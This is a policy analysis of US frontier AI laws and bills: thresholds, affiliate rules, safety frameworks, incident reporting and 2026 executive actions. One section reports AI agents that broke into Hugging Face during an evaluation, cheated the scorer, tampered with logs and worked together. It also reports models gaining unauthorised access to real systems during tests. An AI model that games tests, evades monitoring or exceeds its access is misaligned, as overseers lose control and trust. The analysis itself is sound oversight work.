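Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July 2026 with sponsors from both parties. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. The bill keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds two tiers that depend on both revenue and AI spending. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said that "not every AI developer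 should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act is a bill pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). As of mid-September, none of the AI bills that committees cleared over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In early December, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) still described a federal standard as only a possibility. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends in January, so the sponsors may have to reintroduce the Act in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

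The bill's definitions would matter a great deal if it passed. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of those the bill targets.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes federal legislation that would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. ARI calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability and wants the regulator to move to a definition based on capabilities once it has a workable one.

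| Measure | Compute test | Money test | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | None | Above $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research, spent or planned | Proposal |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Large tier: revenue above $500 million in the previous year | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Large tier: same as California | Enacted, in force from 1 January 2027 |
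| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Large tier: same as California | Enacted, in force from 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 | Large tier: over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion. Very large tier: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Bill, not passed |
| ARI blueprint | At least 10^26 | At least $100 million on training in the past year | Proposal |

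### Revenue, spending and time

Revenue is a rough guide to whether a company can afford to comply, but it includes everything the company sells. A supermarket group with $10 billion in sales would therefore become a large frontier developer in California if it trained a single frontier model. Spending on AI instead indicates how much development is under way, whether or not anyone is buying the results.

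SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year so that the large tier applies to "well-resourced frontier developers". Revenue can be a poor measure of resources because investors put billions of dollars into AI companies that have no products to sell. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can act on them.

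The period a test covers also affects when a developer enters and leaves the large tier. Suppose a lab that already has a frontier model starts selling access in March 2027 and earns $200 million a month. California's test uses the previous calendar year, so the lab would not join the large tier until 1 January 2028. The FRONTIER Act looks back over 36 months and repeats the calculation on the first day of each month. If the lab had already spent $1 billion on AI, it would enter that bill's large tier on 1 April 2027. The longer period also keeps a developer in the tier for some time after it cuts its spending.

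The federal figures are three-year totals, so they are lower than they look. Revenue of $50 million over 36 months averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of the state figure. Spending of $1 billion averages $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample amount. The federal large tier would include some heavily funded developers with modest sales that the states' large tiers exclude. The very large tier requires average spending of $3.3 billion a year, so it would contain far fewer companies.

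The two spending tests also count different activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only work on general-purpose models. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating artificial intelligence, whether or not the system is general-purpose. The cost of software that ranks advertisements would probably count, as would safety testing. A developer just below $1 billion could therefore cross the threshold by testing its models more thoroughly. Few companies will be that close to it, but the drafters could easily fix this by excluding spending on security and evaluation.

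Spending thresholds also become outdated, though perhaps more slowly than compute thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company trigger to need far fewer revisions. But a year after their paper, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act chose an average of $3.3 billion a year to identify the largest developers. As AI budgets grow, a $1 billion threshold will cover companies well short of the frontier.

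The FRONTIER Act lets a Commerce Department official raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, with a review at least every two years. If small developers became more dangerous, Congress would have to amend the law to lower the thresholds. This limit is strange because the bill also directs the official to set thresholds according to catastrophic risk.

### Four invented firms

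Four hypothetical companies show how much the choice of test matters.

The first is a research lab founded 14 months ago. It has spent $5 billion in the past year, including $2 billion on training, and has a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. It has no products, no revenue and no controlling investor.

A technology group earns $80 billion a year, mostly from advertising. It spends $4 billion a year on AI, nearly all of it on systems that rank posts and advertisements. One of its subsidiaries has trained a single frontier model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The subsidiary spent $600 million on general-purpose AI last year, half of it on training, and $1.2 billion over three years. Its own sales are $10 million a year.

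A distillation firm has 40 employees, $15 million in revenue and a research budget of $20 million. It trains a 30-billion-parameter model on the outputs of a much stronger one, using 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 2% of the American threshold.

Finally, an established developer earns $6 billion a year and spends $4 billion a year on general-purpose AI. It prefers efficient designs and runs many models together, and its largest training run used 8 × 10^25 operations.

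| Firm | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act | ARI blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab without revenue | Covered | Frontier developer, but not large | Frontier developer, but not large | Covered |
| Technology group's subsidiary | Not covered | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer | Covered |
| Distillation firm | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
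| Established developer below 10^26 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The state laws produce their most awkward result for the lab. Its model is above the threshold and its budget is enormous, but it has only the basic duties of a frontier developer because it has sold nothing. The FRONTIER Act has the same problem despite its spending test, because the lab has spent five times the amount required for the large tier but doesn't meet the $50 million revenue requirement. A lab could stay in this position for years if it intends to use its models internally before selling anything.

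A pure company trigger can also miss frontier developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording would leave out the technology group's subsidiary, which has trained a frontier model, because the group spends only $600 million a year on general-purpose AI. A lower spending threshold would cover the subsidiary, but also other companies that have never trained a frontier model.

The established developer meets both financial tests for the federal very large tier, with $18 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending over three years. These figures don't matter under the bill because the compute test comes first. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach makes the most difference for this company. If its combined systems are as capable as a single frontier model, the three state laws, the FRONTIER Act and the ARI blueprint all leave out a developer with the money and technology to cause serious harm.

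### Why joint tests keep both gaps

When a law joins two tests with "and", it covers only firms that meet both, so adding a requirement can remove companies from a tier but never add any. A tier that requires both the compute test and the revenue test excludes the established developer, which fails the compute test, and the lab, which fails the revenue test. It also excludes the distillation firm.

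A law that covers only companies meeting both a revenue test and a compute test may miss some dangerous developers, but legislators have good reasons to accept this. A revenue test alone would cover every large bank and retailer, and a compute test alone would cover more small developers as computing becomes cheaper. Requiring both spares companies that one test alone would burden unnecessarily.

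A law could instead join the tests with "or", applying to any developer that has a model trained with more than 10^26 operations or spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI. It would then cover the lab, the subsidiary and the established developer, but also a small firm that trained one unremarkable model above the compute threshold in 2030. Covering the small firm seems tolerable if the law requires only a short disclosure, but much less so if it requires expensive audits.

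The state laws and the FRONTIER Act soften the effect of "and" by using tiers. Compute alone decides which developers have the basic duties, and the money test decides which of them also have the heavier ones. The lab therefore still has the basic duties, but the established developer has neither set because it never becomes a frontier developer.

A legislature could cover the lab without redesigning the law. California could define a large frontier developer as one with either $500 million in revenue or, say, $1 billion in annual AI spending. Covering the established developer would take a larger change, because the law would have to include companies with no model above the threshold.

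### Splitting a company to stay below the line

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect critics to object that a developer could divide itself into several companies. For example, a business that spends $1.5 billion a year on research could create three sister companies and have each spend $500 million. Since the sample wording refers to an "individual or entity", each company would be counted separately and fall below the $1 billion threshold.

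Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long dealt with this. Courts sometimes "pierce the veil", disregarding the legal separation between a company and its owners when the owners have abused it. In bankruptcy, a judge can combine the assets and debts of related companies. Labour law can treat separate firms as a single employer if they operate as one business, and banking law groups companies under common control. They add that evasion would be easy to spot because so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier.

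The state laws settle this in their text rather than leaving it to the courts, by adding the revenue of the developer's parent, subsidiaries and sister companies to its own. The technology group's subsidiary earns only $10 million a year, but its relevant revenue in California is more than $80 billion. A developer would likewise gain nothing by keeping its models in a research company and selling access through a sister company. The reply to the objection is strong for arrangements of this kind, but how often firms change their structure or size to avoid a threshold is an empirical question.

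The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate has a gap for direct ownership. California's SB 53 covers control "directly or indirectly", but the federal bill covers only control "through an intermediary", whether the affiliate is a parent, subsidiary or sister company. The definition would clearly apply if the technology group owned its subsidiary through a holding company. If the group owned it directly, there would be no intermediary, and a literal reading would leave the parent out. The subsidiary's own revenue over 36 months is $30 million, so it would then drop out of the very large tier and qualify for no other higher tier. This looks like a drafting mistake, since Trahan's office describes the totals simply as "measured with affiliates". Adding SB 53's wording would correct it.

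The affiliate rules create a harder problem because they combine related companies' money but not their compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and a sister company trains it further with another 5 × 10^25. The model's total is 1.2 × 10^26, above the threshold. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to exceed the threshold, and neither company has done so alone.

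New York's law uses the same definition of a frontier developer but handles this case better, because it defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". That should let the state treat the two companies as one. The engrossed text of Illinois's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same language. SB 53's list of definitions doesn't include "person", so California might have to rely on a doctrine such as veil piercing.

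Affiliate rules also depend on what counts as control, and SB 53 sets no ownership percentage. A cloud company might own 30% of a lab, supply all its chips and sell its models to customers without having the power to appoint its directors. Whether the cloud company's revenue counts toward the lab's would depend on the details of their contracts. Young labs often depend on a few large investors, and some of these arrangements exist for ordinary commercial reasons rather than to avoid regulation.

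New York will collect some of the information needed to settle such cases. A privately held large frontier developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owners. But only large frontier developers have to file. A company that stays below $500 million by splitting itself doesn't have to name its owners, so the state would need another way to discover that the resulting companies are connected.

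### When small firms have dangerous models

Ball and Ramakrishnan are more troubled by the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread until developers well behind the frontier can produce a model that helps people make biological weapons. The distillation firm is too small to be covered by any test in the table, even if its affiliates are counted.

California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models that are behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

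Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that rules for the largest developers would still be necessary. The most advanced systems may be the first to deceive their developers in sophisticated ways, and their greater autonomy may make familiar dangers worse. A government would want to know about these developments even if many smaller firms also needed attention. This is a good defence of company-based rules, but those rules would still leave the smaller firms unregulated.

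For those firms, the paper considers a separate company-based regime with its own trigger. That could work if only a manageable number of developers had the dangerous capability, but the authors doubt this would last long. Strict limits on possessing or using powerful models would reach more people, but would threaten personal liberty and might achieve little without close international cooperation. The authors are more confident about making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models for defence. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate the remaining risks.

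Rules for large developers can still affect small ones indirectly. The distillation firm depends on a stronger model's outputs, and a law could require that model's developer to watch for customers who collect outputs at scale. This would make unauthorised distillation harder while the stronger model remained closed, but it would not help once someone had published the weights of a comparable model.

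Under California's and New York's wording, a small firm that modifies an open-weight frontier model would normally fall outside the law because it has not itself used 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act and the engrossed Illinois text are less clear. Both count the original training run towards a model's total, and neither states as clearly that the developer must have supplied all of that compute. A court that read them broadly could treat a firm with a small budget as a frontier developer, though the firm would still be too small for the higher tiers.

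The objection about small firms supports a capability trigger, or rules on what people do with AI. It isn't a reason to prefer compute thresholds to company thresholds, because the distillation firm is far below both. The problem is more urgent the faster smaller developers can reproduce a dangerous capability after it first appears at the frontier. If that takes several years, supervising the largest companies gives governments time to prepare, but if it takes only a few months, the warning may come too late to do much good.

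## Duties on the whole company: safety frameworks, internal use and incident reports

Some duties make sense only for a whole company, because it vets its staff, secures its computers and briefs its board for all its models at once, including those it never releases. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such duties, mostly for large frontier developers, and the FRONTIER Act would add federal ones. The main objection to these laws is that developers write much of the standard they must meet.

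### What a rule about one model leaves out

Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model in-house to trade on financial markets. The danger depends partly on the model, but also on the trading strategy, the other software involved and the staff in charge. Problems can also spread between models. If a developer relies on a model with hidden harmful goals to train its successors or watch for intruders, testing the next model before release may come too late.

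They describe a range of possible duties without endorsing any. A light regime would require developers to disclose how they train and test models and guard against sabotage by insiders. A stricter one might make each developer appoint a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, or bring in independent auditors before its riskiest decisions. The strictest would resemble the supervision of nuclear power plants, with a licence for each site, continuous inspections and security clearances for staff.

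Some of these practices are hard to regulate. For example, a statute requiring developers to protect their algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods and designs that make their models better, might tell foreign governments what to steal if it described the most dangerous methods. The statute could instead require sound security across the company, but then someone would have to judge what is sound. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that it isn't obvious how to regulate such practices, or whether to do so.

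The case for company-wide duties is clearer for disclosure. If developers must disclose risks only when they release a new model, the law has to define "new". A developer might update its model every two weeks, with no single update changing much, but after six months the model could exploit software flaws that it could not exploit before. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the developer disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or deploying, and how it had looked for them. Between these reports, it would also disclose any major decision likely to add substantial capability or risk. Nobody would need to decide where one model ends and the next begins. The regulator would still have to decide which capabilities are "major", but that decision at least concerns risk.

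The state laws mostly keep the older approach for public disclosure. Developers publish a transparency report for each new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and a large developer explains in its safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

### What a safety framework must contain

Under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, a large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework covering ten topics. Some are about assessing models, such as which capabilities would make one potentially catastrophic, what safeguards the developer would then apply, and how it uses outside evaluators. Others are about the organisation, including how it secures unreleased weights against cyberattacks, responds to incidents, and uses internal governance to ensure staff follow the framework. The developer must also describe how it reviews its assessments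 and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally".

The framework has to address only catastrophic risk, which the statute defines narrowly as a foreseeable risk that the developer's activities will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A framework could therefore omit discrimination in hiring.

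The ten topics do not include staff vetting or the protection of algorithmic secrets. The closest is a requirement to describe how the company stops "internal or external parties" from altering or transferring unreleased weights. A developer that guards its weights closely could comply even if it protects its training methods poorly. California has enacted some of the company-wide duties that Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind, but two of their main examples are largely missing.

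New York's list of topics is the same, but the duty is slightly stricter. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A regulator could use that wording to reject a framework that contains only general statements. New York also lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services write regulations and consider further reporting requirements. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, has no comparable general power under SB 53.

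Illinois uses California's wording, but its framework duty begins in January 2028. Its whistleblower protection starts a year earlier, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm considers the three laws similar enough to form a de facto national standard, since developers of frontier models operate across the country. If so, developers will often follow the strictest state's rules everywhere.

### Reports on internal use

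A company can rely on a model long before most people can use it. In a risk report from April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its most capable model and said that staff used it heavily for coding and generating data. Outside the company, only some customers had access, through a limited preview. Under the state definitions, even a limited preview counts as deployment and would require a transparency report, while use by employees alone would not.

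The three state laws partly fill this gap. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large frontier developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California the developer can choose the alternative schedule and inform the state, but in New York and Illinois the state must agree to it.

These reports may contain little, because the state receives only a summary of the risk assessment and none of the laws specifies how often or how thoroughly a developer must assess the risk. The laws also don't define "internal use." The term clearly covers engineers using a model to write code for the company's products, but it is less clear whether it covers running the same model through a safety test.

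ARI proposes more specific filings on one kind of internal use, the automation of AI research. It models them on the quarterly reports that listed American companies file. Each developer would report measures that an auditor could check, such as the share of its computing power used for autonomous research and the share of the resulting work that a person examines. If automation changed materially between reports, the developer would have four business days to tell the government.

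Suppose a developer's models did 20% of its research computing in March and 60% in June, while staff went from checking half of the models' work to checking a tenth. Both changes could happen without a new model, and an assessment of catastrophic risk might not mention them. A regulator that saw the figures could ask whether anyone still understood what the research systems were doing. The figures would not show that the research was dangerous. Developers might also count "autonomous" work differently, so ARI would leave the measurement rules to the regulator.

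### Incident reports and whistleblowers

All three states define a "critical safety incident" as any of the same four events. The first is when someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and the third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

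The definition leaves out some alarming events. If a foreign government stole the weights of a frontier model and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. The theft of a training method would not count either, unless catastrophic harm followed. By the time someone was hurt and the developer had to report the theft, the state would have lost its best opportunity to respond.

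California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In all three states, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These duties apply to every frontier developer, large or not. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, and the states will publish only anonymised annual summaries.

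A company may fail to recognise an incident or prefer not to report it, so whistleblower protection is valuable. California and Illinois protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the employee who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. These provisions do not protect an engineer whose job has nothing to do with these risks, although general whistleblower law may still apply.

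California makes retaliation cases easier for employees to win. Once an employee shows that their report probably contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. New York dropped such protections from its final law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) notes that earlier drafts included them.

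### Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act

Section 4 of the federal bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives text, closely follows the state laws. It would require large frontier developers to publish and comply with frameworks and to summarise their assessments of internal use. It differs from the state laws most in how it defines an incident.

| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
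|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | One year after enactment, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if later |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Same as New York | Every three months, or on a schedule the Commerce Department accepts |
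| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Theft of weights or loss of control | Only if someone is hurt | Only if someone is hurt | Only if someone is hurt | Always |
| Specific whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | None in section 4 |

Under the bill, a developer would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, and any theft of model weights even if nobody had misused them. This is a much better design for an early warning system. It would also produce more reports, some of them trivial, because the bill doesn't define "loss of control". On a literal reading, an agent that ignores an instruction to stop and runs for another ten seconds might qualify.

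In other respects section 4 requires less than California. Its list of framework topics has no separate entry for managing the risks of internal use, so it lacks California's reference to models that circumvent oversight. The developer would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, but that covers only the decision to begin, not what happens afterwards. Section 4 also prohibits knowingly false statements only in transparency reports, whereas the states prohibit misleading statements about catastrophic risk more generally and about a large developer's compliance with its framework.

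### How the EU reaches company procedures from a model

The EU imposes similar duties on companies, but they depend on the model a company provides. The AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *From Principles to Rules*). A provider would struggle to do this without organising its staff around it, and the Code of Practice describes how. Signatories agree to keep a safety and security framework, assign responsibility for systemic risk at different levels of the company, protect unreleased weights against insiders as well as outsiders, and refrain from retaliating against workers who raise concerns.

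The earlier 400-billion-parameter model would bring its developer into this regime, and a developer that has signed the Code would then have to manage risk as an organisation. But the duties still concern the risks of models in that class. If the developer also had an unusually dangerous model trained with 10^24 operations, the EU would have to designate that model before the duties applied to it. A developer that doesn't sign the voluntary Code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

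### Two incidents before release

Two sets of events in 2026 show what company-wide duties add. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its internal models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents were trying to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research then investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents worked together for days to trick the scoring system into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

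The same month, Anthropic disclosed that several of its own models, including an internal research model, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

A rule that took effect at release would have done little about models still under test. Even giving a frontier model to a testing partner doesn't count as deployment in California if the main purpose is evaluation. But SB 53 was in force, and both companies are large enough for its strictest tier. Assuming the models had used more than 10^26 operations, each company already needed a framework describing its incident response, its internal governance, and its handling of models that circumvent oversight. Each also had to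 comply with that framework, and the whistleblower rules protected the employees responsible for these risks.

It is much less certain that either company had to report these events as critical safety incidents. The events did not involve injuries or damage on a catastrophic scale, so the only plausible category is deception. OpenAI's agents tried to mislead the scoring system in an evaluation meant to test hacking rather than deceit. The state could argue that this subverted the company's monitoring. OpenAI could reply that a scoring system is not a safety control, or that the cheating did not materially increase catastrophic risk. The state's argument is weaker for Anthropic's models, because a model can gain unauthorised access to a system without deceiving its developer.

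The federal definition would make a report more likely in both cases, because a loss of control would count even if no one is injured. Agents that leave a test environment and break into another company's computers seem to be a clear example of this. Models that reach real systems because someone left a test connected to the internet are a less clear one.

Short reporting deadlines also help less than they seem to. Suppose a model under test breaks into a hospital's computers, and its developer notices only two months later. The 72-hour period in New York and Illinois begins only when the developer learns enough to suspect an incident, so a company that monitors its tests badly gets more time to report than one that monitors them well. If the model had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, California would encourage a report but not require one, however serious the incident.

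The internet connection was left open in July because two organisations failed to coordinate, and no test of the model's abilities would have revealed the problem. Anthropic's response also concerned its procedures. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched the records of recent evaluations for similar problems and found configuration errors that models had exploited without compromising any outside system. A company-wide duty can require this kind of work without specifying which model made it necessary.

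METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, to learn why a model misbehaved and how its training contributed. The states require companies to report only the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description and whether it was associated with internal use. New York's office could ask for more, since the law expressly allows it to consider requiring additional information after such an incident.

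### When companies write their own standard

A duty to comply with a safety framework requires only what the framework itself requires. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. It adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

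A law that punishes developers for breaking their own safety frameworks gives them a reason to make vague promises. Suppose two developers have the same safety practices, but one promises to shut down a test within an hour if a model reaches an outside system, while the other promises to "respond appropriately". If both take two days, the first has broken its framework and may have to pay a penalty, while the second can argue that two days was appropriate. New York's demand for detail reduces the incentive to be vague but doesn't remove it, since a developer can describe a weak procedure in detail.

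Defenders of the state laws can answer that an enforceable promise is still better than a voluntary one. Previously, no law written for the purpose required a developer to follow its published policy. Now the developer must follow the policy while it is in force and must not mislead the public about whether it does. Within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification. These rules make it harder for companies to abandon commitments quietly, but they offer little protection against a company that weakens its policy openly, because the state cannot reject the justification and the public may learn of the change only after it is made.

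The FRONTIER Act would give the government more control over what safety frameworks contain. Within 180 days of enactment, a Commerce Department official would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, covering every topic in section 4, and review those requirements at least once a year. Depending on who held the office, the requirements might set demanding standards for testing and security or only list the headings a framework should have. For very large developers, the bill adds outside assessors who would judge whether the framework was adequate.

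ARI's blueprint is stricter because the minimum requirements for safety frameworks could only rise. Every framework would cover five areas: weapons capable of mass harm, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each, the developer would explain how it tests for the risk and why those tests are sufficient, what results would require safeguards, and when it would notify the government. A named officer would be responsible for the framework. The regulator would update the minimum requirements periodically, drawing on developers' practices, government analysis and independent research.

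If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the regulator could require it of all developers in the next cycle. This would stop companies from lowering standards together, but it might also make them cautious about trying new safeguards in public. A developer that voluntarily spent $50 million on better security could find the expense compulsory the following year. But a company that had already paid for the safeguard might welcome a rule that made its competitors pay too.

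ARI would let technical requirements loosen as safety research advances, provided the public's margin of safety never fell. This is sensible in principle, since permanently requiring an obsolete test would waste money. But the regulator would have to compare safety margins under the old and new methods, and estimates of AI risk are still so uncertain that it might keep an outdated requirement because it could not show that removing it was safe.

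### Principles or detailed rules

Much of this dispute is about how specific a duty should be and who makes it specific. Schuett and colleagues contrast high-level principles, such as requiring frontier systems to be safe and secure, with rules that prescribe particular actions, such as following a named protocol when testing for dangerous capabilities. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they become outdated and can encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better to new technology and suit cases where the regulator doesn't yet know which behaviour is best, but they cost more to enforce because someone has to decide what they mean in each case.

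The state laws combine rules and principles. A 72-hour deadline is a rule, because a company either meets it or doesn't. The safety framework duty is closer to a principle, but the developer writes the details and must then follow them.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles and becoming more specific over time. In the meantime, regulators and third parties should closely monitor how developers comply, and governments should urgently build their own expertise. They assume, among other things, that safety practices are still immature, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so close oversight is essential to the proposal. A state that lets developers write frameworks but lacks the staff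 to examine them would be following only part of it.

The assumptions also don't apply equally to every practice. Nobody yet knows the best way to test whether a model is deceiving its developer, so a detailed rule would probably be wrong or soon out of date. By comparison, isolating a test environment is ordinary computer security. A regulator could require developers to confirm before each cybersecurity evaluation that the agents cannot reach outside systems, and to keep logs that the agents cannot alter. Developers would need an exception for tests that require the internet, and some agents might still find a way out. But an inspector could check compliance in an afternoon, without first deciding what "secure" means.

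## Control at the point of release: disclosure, review and emergency orders

Governments can intervene at release in several ways, from requiring a developer to publish a document to ordering a model off the market. In the summer of 2026, the United States tried most of them within about six weeks, although Congress had passed no law for the purpose. The episode is the best evidence so far of how developers behave when an official can delay a launch.

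### From a published report to a licence

The mildest control at release is a requirement that the developer publish a report with the model. Under California's SB 53, every frontier developer must give the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on using it. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer, not just large ones, to report on its model's capabilities and risk assessments, although it could redact details to protect trade secrets or national security. The invented lab with a $5 billion budget and no revenue would therefore have to cover catastrophic risk in its federal report, even though it could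 omit the subject from its Californian one.

Neither measure lets an official delay a release because of what the report contains. Since the developer can publish the report on the day of release, outsiders may not learn of a danger until customers already have the model. The report is more useful after release, as a dated record of what the developer claimed to know.

In voluntary testing, government evaluators examine a model before release, but the developer decides whether to act on the results. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does much of this testing.

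A waiting period gives evaluators a fixed amount of time, after which the developer may release the model. With case-by-case approval, the developer cannot release it until an official agrees. The difference matters most when the agency is slow, because an understaffed agency lets models through without proper scrutiny under a waiting period but delays every launch if its approval is required.

An order to withdraw a model comes after release, so it is the only one of these measures that can respond to what people discover once the model is in use.

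The stronger forms come from *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. They argued that dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and that capabilities then spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and a way to enforce compliance. One option was to penalise violations afterwards. Another was to require a government licence before a developer widely deployed a frontier model, and perhaps before it trained one, as governments already do for activities such as air travel and drug manufacturing. The paper warned that licensing might be too burdensome for the models of 2023 and would be justified only for the riskiest activities.

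A licence of this kind combines approval with standards that the developer can read in advance. The system that developed in Washington in 2026 largely worked as an approval process, but it gave developers very few such standards.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The White House had called off a signing ceremony on 21 May over worries about American competitiveness, and the final text cut the government's review window from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

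The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) covers models based on how well they can carry out cyber operations, regardless of their size. It directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring this capability, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". The order does not address biological weapons.

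Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model in development was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

Under the text, the review of up to 30 days happens before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. News reports often described it as happening before public release. If a developer planned a month of limited access before selling to everyone, the government could start testing two months before the public launch.

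The order creates no duty for developers. It states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement, and that nobody can enforce the order in court. The law firm Skadden nevertheless advised developers, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. The disclaimer covers only powers under that section, so an agency could still use some other law, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

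### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two products based on the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic provided it only through the Project Glasswing programme to selected organisations doing defensive cybersecurity work.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, wherever they were. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

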